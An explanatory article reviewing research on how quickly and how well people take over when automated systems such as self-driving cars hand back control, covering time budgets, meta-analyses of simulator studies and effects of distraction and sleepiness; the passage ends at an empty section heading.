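# How quickly humans take over when automated systems hand back control

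## What happens between a machine's request and a human's action

With human backup, an automated system works alone until it meets something it cannot handle, and then a person takes over. A car that steers itself along a motorway prompts its driver to take the wheel before roadworks. A driverless taxi stopped by a closed street requests guidance from a remote employee on which way it may go. Some AI chat services promise that a human will look at a worrying conversation, or direct the user to a crisis or medical advice line, where a counsellor or nurse has to answer. In all these cases, the person helps only if they take the right action before the problem causes harm.

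A handback is the moment an automated system stops handling a task and passes it to a person. A takeover request is the signal for that person to take over, such as a chime, a lamp or a message on a screen. Some researchers use these terms differently. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, a classification of control changes in cars, Wintersberger, Green and Riener call the transfer to the driver a "handover" and the transfer to the car a "handback".

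### The stages of a handback

At a supermarket self-checkout, the whole sequence can take less than a minute. Suppose a shopper leans a bag on the scale. The till takes two seconds to register a weight that doesn't match the basket and one more to light a red lamp. The attendant is looking the other way and notices the lamp after five seconds, but then needs twenty more to finish checking another shopper's age. Walking over and working out the problem takes ten seconds, and pressing the override takes two. The till locks again because the bag is still on the scale, and moving the bag and pressing the override again takes five more. The shopper has waited forty-five seconds, and pressing the override faster would have made almost no difference. If three tills had locked at once, the last shopper would also have waited for the attendant to clear the other two.

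The delay begins before any request goes out. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on control rooms in the process industries, describes how automatic control can hide a fault. Because the controller keeps correcting a drifting variable, the operator sees no trend until the drift is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Experiments seldom count this stage. As Wintersberger and colleagues note, most start timing when the system issues its request, and even that moment is unclear if a sound and a light do not begin together.

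The request then has to reach someone who can stop what they are doing. For a driver, stopping is partly mental and partly physical, since they may have to leave a game, put down a meal or turn their seat back towards the wheel. In an office or a call centre, the request joins a queue, and its waiting time is how long it stays there before someone picks it up.

Next the person has to build situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This takes time. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once cannot prepare this way and acts on very little information.

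For a person already at the controls, takeover time runs from the takeover request to their first deliberate control action. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) count that action as begun when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has passed 10% of its travel. Other researchers end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject that endpoint partly because two earlier studies found that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between traffic scenarios. Timing only the hands' return could therefore miss most of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one.

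A prompt action may still fail. Wintersberger and colleagues separate "sufficient" control, when the driver is physically able to drive, from "full" control, when the driver also has complete situation awareness, and they point out that few studies include the time needed to get that far. The time budget, which is the time the system allows between its request and the moment it stops coping or reaches the hazard, has to cover all of it. Liang and colleagues write it as a sum:

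Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after a driver takes over to steady the car and finish the manoeuvre. The average buffer, calculated from the time budgets that earlier experimenters recommended, is more than twice as long as the average takeover time. So most of the time a driver needs may come after the takeover, the event that experimenters usually measure. Lengthening the budget helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

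If nobody responds, a vehicle can put itself in a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach unaided, which is usually a stop. Bainbridge recommended much the same for industrial plants, with automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot do this in flight. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

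### Harder cases and less practice

Bainbridge's main argument is that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave the person who takes over with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

Operators also lose skill while the automation is in control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After months of only watching, a once-skilled operator may be inexperienced again. Yet a handback usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift does. Operators can't solve this by watching more closely, because attention is limited. Citing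 vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument relies on other people's studies, mostly of plant operators and pilots, not on a new experiment. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so loss of skill should be a bigger problem for a motorist whose car requests help twice a year than for an office worker who answers requests from driverless taxis all day. However, the office worker still has to handle the cases that the machine could not solve.

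### Who the backup is

How long each stage lasts depends a good deal on where the person is when the machine sends the request. A driver or pilot is already at the controls and oversees only one machine, so requests don't queue. The response time depends mainly on how far the person's attention and hands have moved from the task, and how long both take to return.

Other backup staff are on duty but shared. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle advice or approval without steering it. One assistant may serve many vehicles, so a vehicle may have to wait for help even if the assistant reacts quickly. Aviation researchers have studied a similar arrangement. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper, concerns teams of m remote pilots who together manage N aircraft and have to keep switching between aircraft and tasks.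 In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued that predictions of how many uncrewed aircraft one operator can control must model the sources of waiting, because the waits themselves could lead to a system failure.

A third arrangement relies on someone who is not standing by, such as a clinician who calls back or a reviewer who works through a queue of flagged conversations. The service first has to find this person, or the person has to reach the right item in the queue. Shared staff and people who call back both still need time to understand the case, but the queue usually matters more. Its length depends on how many people are working and whether anyone works overnight.

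### Levels of driving automation

Much of the evidence on handbacks comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides a standard scale of what the person is supposed to do at each level of automation, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation).

At Level 2 the car handles steering and speed while the driver supervises throughout. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety regulator, sums this up as "you drive, you monitor". A Level 2 car may make a mistake without sending any request, because the driver is responsible for spotting it. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its limits, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle needs no human driver, so any human help comes from outside the vehicle. A Level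 4 system works within limited service areas, while a Level 5 system would work on all roads in all conditions. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

A car's automation level describes the role a person is expected to play, which may differ from what the person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The level specifies who is supposed to respond, but not how quickly that person will.

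### What the measures leave out

Averages can hide very slow responses. If nine requests each get an answer in 5 seconds and the tenth takes 155 seconds, the average is 20 seconds, which matches none of the responses, and the median, or middle value, is 5. Takeover times are skewed in this way. Liang and colleagues report that a non-negligible share of drivers need much longer than the mean, so a time budget based on the mean gives them too little time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, criticised designing around means and medians after finding that drivers busy with another task were slower to respond and more variable. Designers have to accommodate "the full range of response times", as Stanton put it in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A high percentile is more informative. The 95th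 percentile is the time within which 95 of every 100 responses arrive, though it doesn't show how slow the other five are.

The time to first touch doesn't show whether the touch was the right response, and it depends on how the experimenter defines a touch. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest counting a brake press from 5% of pedal movement, while Liang and colleagues use 10%, so the same press can produce two different takeover times. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the measures used in Level 3 takeover experiments and found no standard set, which makes results hard to combine.

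Services that take calls and messages publish other figures. The answer rate is the share of contacts routed to a service that a person answers. It doesn't measure the wait, so two lines may each answer 90 calls in 100, one within ten seconds and the other after ten minutes. Abandonment means a caller or texter disconnects before a person answers. If a service averages only the waits of people it answered, the average leaves out everyone who gave up, including those who waited longest. Overflow means sending an unanswered contact to another centre after a set wait. This can raise the answer rate, but if the second centre measures the wait from when the call reaches it, the time already spent at the first centre may not be included in either centre's average.

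Managers who plan staffing start with the offered load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. Thirty requests an hour at four minutes each make two hours of work per hour, enough to keep two people busy on average. The offered load doesn't account for when requests arrive. In a surge, requests arrive together because they share a cause, such as a storm or a power cut. If all thirty came in at once, two people would need the full hour to clear them, and the last two requests would wait 56 minutes before anyone started on them.

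### What a promise of human backup amounts to

A company's guarantee of human backup covers its slowest cases and worst hours, so good performance at ordinary times is not enough to support it. Suppose staff on a telephone line answer 95% of 900 daytime calls and half of 100 night calls. The overall answer rate is 90.5%, but a person who calls at night has an even chance of reaching no one. Assessing any such system requires knowing how long the slowest responses take at the worst times, measured from the request to a correct action, and whether the system can stay safe for that long.

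British law comes fairly close to requiring this of cars. Section 7 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Transition demands* (2024), which did not take effect when the Act received royal assent, sets out what the government is to require of vehicles that ask a "user-in-charge" to assume control. The demand must be perceptible to anyone who might legally be that user, with particular regard to people with disabilities. The period allowed must be long enough for the user to prepare and then take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, give a further alert at that point, and deal safely with a user who never responds. The duty extends only as far as the minister considers reasonably practicable. The section sets no number of seconds, and choosing one requires measurements of drivers.

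## Experiments on drivers asked to take back control

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators, where researchers can put a crashed car in the path of a distracted driver without endangering anyone. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment, with 57 participants at Delft University of Technology.

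### A takeover in the simulator

Each participant sat in front of three screens showing a two-lane motorway. After a ten-minute practice drive, the car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participant did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds into the automated drive, the simulator beeped three times and displayed the words "Please Take Over!". A collision was blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead, or about 194 metres at that speed. The participant had to drop the task, take control, pull out to the left, pass the wreck and return to the right-hand lane.

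Each participant took over nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of the memory task. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition. After each takeover, participants rated how satisfied they were with their driving and how much they had worried about an accident. They also said how much more or less time they would have liked.

The simulator logs the steering wheel and pedals throughout. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 articles on takeovers in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* and found that most researchers mark the takeover with the 2-degree steering and 10% braking thresholds. Some laboratories also time how long drivers take to return their eyes to the road, hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. Researchers judge the driving that follows by measures such as the hardest braking,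 the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car came, in seconds, to hitting something.

Other experimenters use different tasks and hazards. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. Games were the most common distraction, appearing in 16 of the studies. Some researchers told participants to treat the distraction as their main job, for instance by exchanging as many emails as they could. Time budgets also vary, although McDonald and colleagues found that 7 seconds was the most common. In some experiments the automation fails without any request, and researchers measure takeover time from when the danger becomes visible.

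### What lengthens and shortens a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times they extracted ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Each of these times is an average for a group of people in one condition, so the standard deviation measures how much conditions differed, and individual drivers must have varied even more. Part of the range comes from what experimenters asked for. In one experiment, participants braked at a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. In another, by Politis and colleagues, drivers given a 60-second countdown averaged 19.8 seconds.

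Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. Their within-study analysis compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as driving with and without a task, so differences can reasonably be attributed to the conditions. Their between-study analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments with the mean takeover times. It used far more data but was open to confounding. For example, studies with better simulators tended to have older participants. Finally, they used a mixed-effects model to estimate each feature's effect while holding the others constant and giving each study its own baseline.

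In the within-study comparisons, drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They took over 1.41 seconds faster when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although five or fewer studies tested each of these. A longer time budget slowed takeovers by 1.35 seconds on average.

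The mixed-effects model predicts the logarithm of the mean takeover time, so each effect multiplies the predicted time. The baseline is a common laboratory condition: automation at Level 3 or above, a takeover request that includes sound, a visual task with nothing in the driver's hands, no other road users to consider, and high urgency, which usually means a collision no more than 8 seconds away. The model's coefficients for this case add up to 0.766, which gives a predicted mean takeover time of e^0.766, or 2.15 seconds. The table shows how the prediction changes when one feature changes.

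| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Device in the driver's hands | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Holding a device multiplies the time by about 1.26. With low urgency as well, the estimate rises to 4.3 seconds, twice the baseline.

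Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some studies compared drivers of about 20 with drivers of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may drive more cautiously, take over promptly even when they could wait, and get less absorbed in other tasks. However, in one experiment cited in a 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.61 for younger ones.

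Mean takeover times and their standard deviations rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to make takeover times more variable, and the slowest drivers may be delayed much more than the average driver.

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 automation in a meta-analysis summarised by NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. According to Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, mean takeover time rose by 0.11 seconds for each extra second of time budget and by 0.9 seconds for each extra lane in the driver's direction. It was 0.3 seconds longer at Level 3 than at Level 2. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, cut takeover time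 by 0.9 seconds, and alerting the driver cut it by 4.1 seconds.

Some of these results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. In Sekadakis's equation, urgent takeovers take 2.3 seconds longer, and takeovers are faster in heavier traffic. The disagreement over urgency may come partly from definitions, since Zhang and colleagues included the time budget in their urgency scale, while Sekadakis entered it as a separate variable. The effect of traffic may also vary with how heavy it is. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis by Gold and colleagues in which takeovers were slowest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre, perhaps because drivers found it harder to tell whether a lane change was possible than on emptier or fuller roads.

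In a regression across experiments, the estimated effect of one feature can also include the effect of another. Sekadakis attributes 4.1 seconds to an alert, which is longer than the average takeover in the 2019 data. In the within-study comparisons from those data, the benefit of a request was 0.58 seconds. Those comparisons are the better guide to the effect of an alert by itself. Even so, both meta-analyses found that takeovers are slower at Level 3 than at Level 2 and that drivers with larger time budgets take longer.

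### Why drivers with more time take longer

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues lists several experiments that varied the time budget. When Gold and colleagues raised it from 5 to 7 seconds, the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. In an experiment by Shahini and colleagues, the means were 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds for budgets of 5, 8 and 10 seconds. Huang and Pitts, however, found almost no difference between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds. Across the studies that McDonald and colleagues pooled, with budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, takeover time rose by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget.

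Zhang and colleagues explain this using Heikki Summala's distinction, from research on braking, between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they want to. Drivers may check the mirrors, shift the seat or settle their hands on the wheel before taking over if they see no immediate danger, but they skip these steps if they are about to hit a stopped car.

A short takeover time may therefore only reflect a short time budget. Suppose a laboratory gives drivers 4 seconds and they take over in 2 on average. This shows that those drivers could respond that fast under pressure, but not that 2 seconds was enough for them to check the next lane, or that they would have chosen to respond that fast with 10 seconds available. A manufacturer that then uses the 2-second figure to justify a 4-second budget is relying on a number that the budget helped to produce.

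Short time budgets also remove slow responses from the data. When a collision is 5 seconds away, no driver can record a takeover time of 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers sometimes failed to react at all, and that the reported means exclude these cases.

Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers without this pressure. In a simulator, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, with and without a distracting task, and were asked to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton. The slowest driver may not have needed that long, since nothing required haste, but the result shows that a car making a routine request, such as before a motorway exit, can't assume that everyone will respond within a time limit taken from emergency experiments. Eriksson warned that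 a lead time of about 7 seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Those actions may be acceptable when avoiding a crash, but they make a routine takeover dangerous.

### Speed and quality

Researchers have measured the speed of takeovers much more often than their quality. *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assessed 107 papers for review and excluded 7 for lacking a measure of time and 21 for lacking an objective measure of quality. All 36 studies in the review by Soares and colleagues report takeover times, but only 9 report time to collision and 8 report crash rates.

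Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they understand the road. Drivers given 7 seconds by Gold and colleagues took over in less than 3 on average but still had poor situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. However, McDonald and colleagues point out that a driver who is eating may decide how to avoid a hazard before finding somewhere to put the food and taking the wheel.

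Some of the delay comes from the time drivers need to redirect their gaze. A driver holding a phone has to look for a place to put it before looking at the road and taking the wheel. Petermeijer and colleagues found that drivers were slower to redirect both gaze and hands after a purely visual request than after sound or vibration. After looking up, the driver still has to scan the road, because a glance straight ahead won't reveal a car in the next lane.

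Distraction also changes what drivers do next. McDonald and colleagues report that drivers who had been busy with another task were more likely to brake than to steer, possibly to buy time for a decision. They held their position in the lane less steadily, strayed out of it more often and took longer to change lanes. They also crashed more in heavy traffic. McDonald and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from starting late and how much from uncertainty about what to do. The difference matters to designers because an earlier request could fix a late start but might not help a driver who misjudges the next lane.

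Drivers can take far longer to regain steady control than to take over. In one condition of an experiment by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off after the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. McDonald and colleagues report that drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady it fully. This situation was harder than an ordinary takeover request, and the figures come from a single experiment.

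In the 51-study meta-analysis, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. In the simulator study *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* (2025), however, crash risk rose with takeover time and fell when the request came earlier. Both results make sense if the shortest times across experiments mostly come from emergencies, where the danger is greatest. Among drivers facing the same hazard, slower ones have less time left to avoid it.

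Sekadakis tested an interface called HADRIAN, which combined visual, sound and touch signals and adapted its feedback to the driver. With HADRIAN, drivers noticed the request to take back control sooner than with a basic interface, but then took longer to take over. They were also less distracted and came close to a collision less often, so judging the two interfaces by takeover time alone would have favored the less safe one.

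Drivers who take over more slowly do not necessarily drive better afterward. Sekadakis sorted drivers into three groups by how they behaved after the request. Passive drivers took over slowly, then accelerated and braked gently. Nervous drivers took over sooner than passive drivers, but their speed varied and they braked abruptly. The group that took over fastest made smoother adjustments than the nervous drivers.

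### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

A fixed time budget is easy to apply because drivers can learn what to expect, engineers can test a car against it, and the car doesn't have to estimate how quickly a particular person will respond. But researchers have not agreed on how long it should be. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds adequate, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate in their 2026 review, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

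Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Wan and Wu wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and found 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked older people how different time budgets felt, and the participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also matters, as Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. No single time budget can suit all of these purposes, although, to protect the slowest drivers, a regulator might still accept one that is too long for most.

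The argument for an adaptive budget is that a driver holding a phone in heavy traffic needs more warning than one watching an empty road. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add the buffer. Earlier work offers a rough guide to the buffer's size. Li, Wang and colleagues tried 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest time that kept collisions within their limit.

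The 2025 experiment at Delft was meant to help design such a scheme. Every driver had 7 seconds to take over, and nobody crashed. Heavier traffic still made the drivers less satisfied, more worried and more inclined to feel short of time. In heavier traffic they also braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. The memory task lowered satisfaction, raised worry and reduced time to collision, but it did not significantly change braking, steering or whether drivers felt they had enough time.

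Liang and colleagues then compared takeovers by how much of the 7 seconds remained after the driver took control. Results were best with 5 to 6 seconds left, and a sixth second made almost no difference. Most drivers wanted a longer budget than they had. Their preferred budget followed a simple line:

Preferred budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A group that took 2 seconds to respond would want about 7.9 seconds in all, and one that took 5 seconds would want about 10.4. The preferred buffer, which is the total minus the takeover time, changed little. The proposed rule sets a time budget by adding 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. On average, its budgets were 13% closer to what drivers said they preferred than a fixed budget of 7 seconds was.

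This result gives limited support for adaptive time budgets, because the budget never changed. A driver had 5 or 6 seconds left only by taking over within 1 or 2. Drivers with more time left may therefore have done better partly because they were alert or traffic was easy, rather than because of the extra time itself. A trial that gave drivers different budgets at random could separate these explanations.

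The comparison with 7 seconds also favours almost any longer budget, because drivers mostly wanted more time. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have matched their preferences just as well. The rule also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.5 seconds gets only 8.80. No participant experienced an adaptive budget, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment could not show whether drivers would take over more safely with one.

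Any adaptive system also depends on accurate predictions. If it mistakes a driver who is slow to take over for a fast one, it shortens the warning for someone who needs more time. Liang and colleagues note in their 2026 review that a crash after such a mistake could be the fault of the system's design and not only of the driver. The warning time also depends on how early the car detects the problem. At 100 km/h, 10 seconds of warning requires detecting the problem 278 metres away, which is impossible when another vehicle cuts in just ahead. Zhang and colleagues concluded that engineers should try to give drivers more time, with longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, instead of aiming for a low mean takeover time. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022, *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*) similarly found that earlier requests allow safer responses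 to conflicts.

### How many drivers miss a budget

Take the older drivers who had been reading, with a mean takeover time of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84. Suppose that their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The bell curve's variance σ² and mean μ are:

σ² = ln(1 + 1.84² / 4.33²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

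μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 = 1.383

The median is e^1.383, or about 4.0 seconds. About 8.3% of drivers would miss a 7-second budget. The natural logarithm of 7 is 1.946, and subtracting μ and dividing by σ gives 1.38. About 8.3% of a bell curve lies more than 1.38 standard deviations above its mean.

Taking over at the last moment would not help much, so the table also counts drivers with less than 4 seconds left, the minimum buffer that Li, Wang and colleagues found.

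| Time budget | Drivers who have not taken over in time | Drivers with less than 4 s left, including those |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% | Nearly all |
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 16% |

The skew matters most for the longest time budget. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of drivers beyond 10 seconds, about a twelfth of the log-normal figure.

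These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The drivers faced little urgency, and many would have hurried if they had only 5 seconds, so the first row is probably too pessimistic. The 4-second buffer comes from a different experiment and may not suit this group. The shape of the distribution's tail is also an assumption, which small experiments can't test well. If 1.2% of drivers need more than 10 seconds, an experiment with 20 people, each taking over once, has a 79% chance of including no such drivers. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled were about that size.

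### What simulators cannot show

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that they also know they are in an experiment. They may therefore be expecting a request, and drivers who can anticipate one take over about half a second sooner, according to Zhang and colleagues. These influences work in opposite directions, so no simple correction would turn a simulator time into a road time.

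Repeated takeovers leave drivers in experiments better prepared than car owners are likely to be. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people drove in several conditions, and the second takeover was about a second faster than the first. The Delft participants practised for ten minutes and then took over nine times, each time after no more than a minute of automated driving. A car owner might get one request after an hour of uneventful motorway driving, or after months without any.

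More realistic equipment may not solve this. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and no distracting task. Zhang and colleagues examined simulator quality separately from other features and found no significant effect on takeover time. The task and the driving situation may therefore matter more than the quality of the simulator. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in seconds. Using a handheld phone probably delays takeover on real roads too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

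Rare failures are the hardest to study in experiments. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that their results can't establish what time budget is safe. Experimenters also choose when the request comes, whereas a real car may detect its limits too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars warned their drivers an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Both times were shorter than the fastest mean takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis.

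## Experiments on tired and newly woken people

Most takeover experiments test people who are awake, practised and expecting a request to take over. Someone backing up an automated system at night may have watched it for hours without incident, be working when people are sleepiest, or be asleep when the request comes.

### Why people respond worse at night

Bainbridge described how people's attention declines when they watch for something that rarely happens. Part of that decline may be sleepiness that a more active task would have hidden. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports an experiment in which people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier when they supervised a self-driving vehicle than when they drove. While supervising, they also drifted into sleep more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention.

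Alertness also follows a daily rhythm, with a low point in the early morning, when night workers may already have been awake for a long time. The European Commission (2021) lists the body clock among the main general causes of fatigue, along with too little sleep and poor sleep. In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021) studied 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, by day after a full night's sleep or at night, with manual control or Level 2 automation. They found that sleepiness came mainly from driving at night. Automation added slightly to it overall but had little or no harmful effect by day. The night drivers were both driving late and in strong need of sleep, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

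Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor performance that follow waking. It can last up to 30 minutes, according to Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*. It is usually worst after deep sleep, and worse when an alarm wakes someone than when they wake by themselves. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, cite a 2011 incident on an Air Canada flight that injured seven passengers. The first officer had returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after waking before returning to duty.

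According to earlier research cited by Tomzig and colleagues, sleep deprivation reduces people's accuracy more than their speed, whereas being newly woken mainly slows people down. A tired person might therefore respond to a takeover request about as quickly as usual but be more likely to make a mistake.

### Sleepy drivers

*Tiredness and level 3*, a 2017 report from the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), describes a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 18 to 87. Half slept no more than five hours the night before, avoided caffeine and drove between 8 p.m. and midnight. The other half slept normally and drove during the day. In each group, 15 people used Level 3 automation and 15 drove manually.

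Trained observers watched the drivers' faces through an infrared camera and rated their tiredness from 0 to 8 every five minutes by counting signs such as yawns and long blinks. Sleep-deprived drivers received the takeover request once they were moderately tired, and rested drivers received it after about an hour. Heavy rain had just begun, and about five seconds later the car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h.

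*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) reports that sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for rested drivers after a long drive. The standard deviations were 2.1 and 0.9 seconds. Lack of sleep mainly lengthened the slow responses, since it slowed only about 30% of the sleep-deprived group.

Here too, drivers switched off the automation quickly. UDV found that 90% had done so within 6 to 7 seconds, but that 12 to 15 seconds passed before 90% had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer. These checks came up to 6 seconds later than among people who had been driving manually throughout. In an earlier experiment in the same series, alert drivers absorbed in another task were about as slow. The tired drivers still coped with the braking car about as well as manual drivers did, although they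 were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake. They may have been cautious, or they may not yet have known whether the next lane was clear.

In some experiments, sleepy drivers were no slower to take over. In *The influence of driver fatigue on take-over performance in highly automated vehicles*, Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer tested 22 people from 6 a.m. after an average of 4.3 hours' sleep. Every three minutes an investigator rated them on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), with a 10 added for people who were falling asleep. Each time a driver reached a new band of sleepiness, the car requested a takeover. Some drivers had to follow a narrowed lane through roadworks, while others had the harder task of changing lanes to pass roadworks as another car approached.

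| Driver's state | Mean takeover time, simple task (takeovers) | Mean takeover time, harder task (takeovers) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1.92 s (11) | 2.97 s (10) |
| Slightly fatigued | 1.82 s (13) | 2.11 s (12) |
| Fatigued | 1.51 s (19) | 1.75 s (12) |
| Falling asleep | 2.67 s (2) | 3.17 s (4) |

Practice probably explains much of the apparent improvement. Drivers were always alert for their first takeover, when they had least practice, and grew sleepier with each later one. Drivers who were falling asleep were slower despite that practice, but only six takeovers support this. How hard drivers braked or swerved did not change significantly with sleepiness.

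Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues, in *Highly automated driving*, ran their experiment on a German motorway. Each of 31 Audi employees sat at a dummy steering wheel while an investigator behind a curtain drove the car. The researchers banned caffeine for five hours beforehand and played relaxing music, but they did not deprive anyone of sleep and ran the drives during working hours. Even so, 63% of participants became extremely drowsy, dozing off or closing their eyes for at least four seconds, after an average of 42 minutes.

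Nine people received takeover requests when alert, drowsy and extremely drowsy. They put their hands on the wheel after an average of 1.74 seconds when alert and 1.49 seconds when extremely drowsy, but the difference was not significant. Some participants made a startled sound at the request when drowsy, but none did when alert. The wheel was a dummy, so the researchers could not tell whether the quick movements would have been safe. In a simulator experiment by Goncalves and colleagues, which Weinbeer and colleagues cite, drowsiness did not affect how soon drivers intervened but did affect the car's sideways acceleration.

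### Drivers woken from sleep

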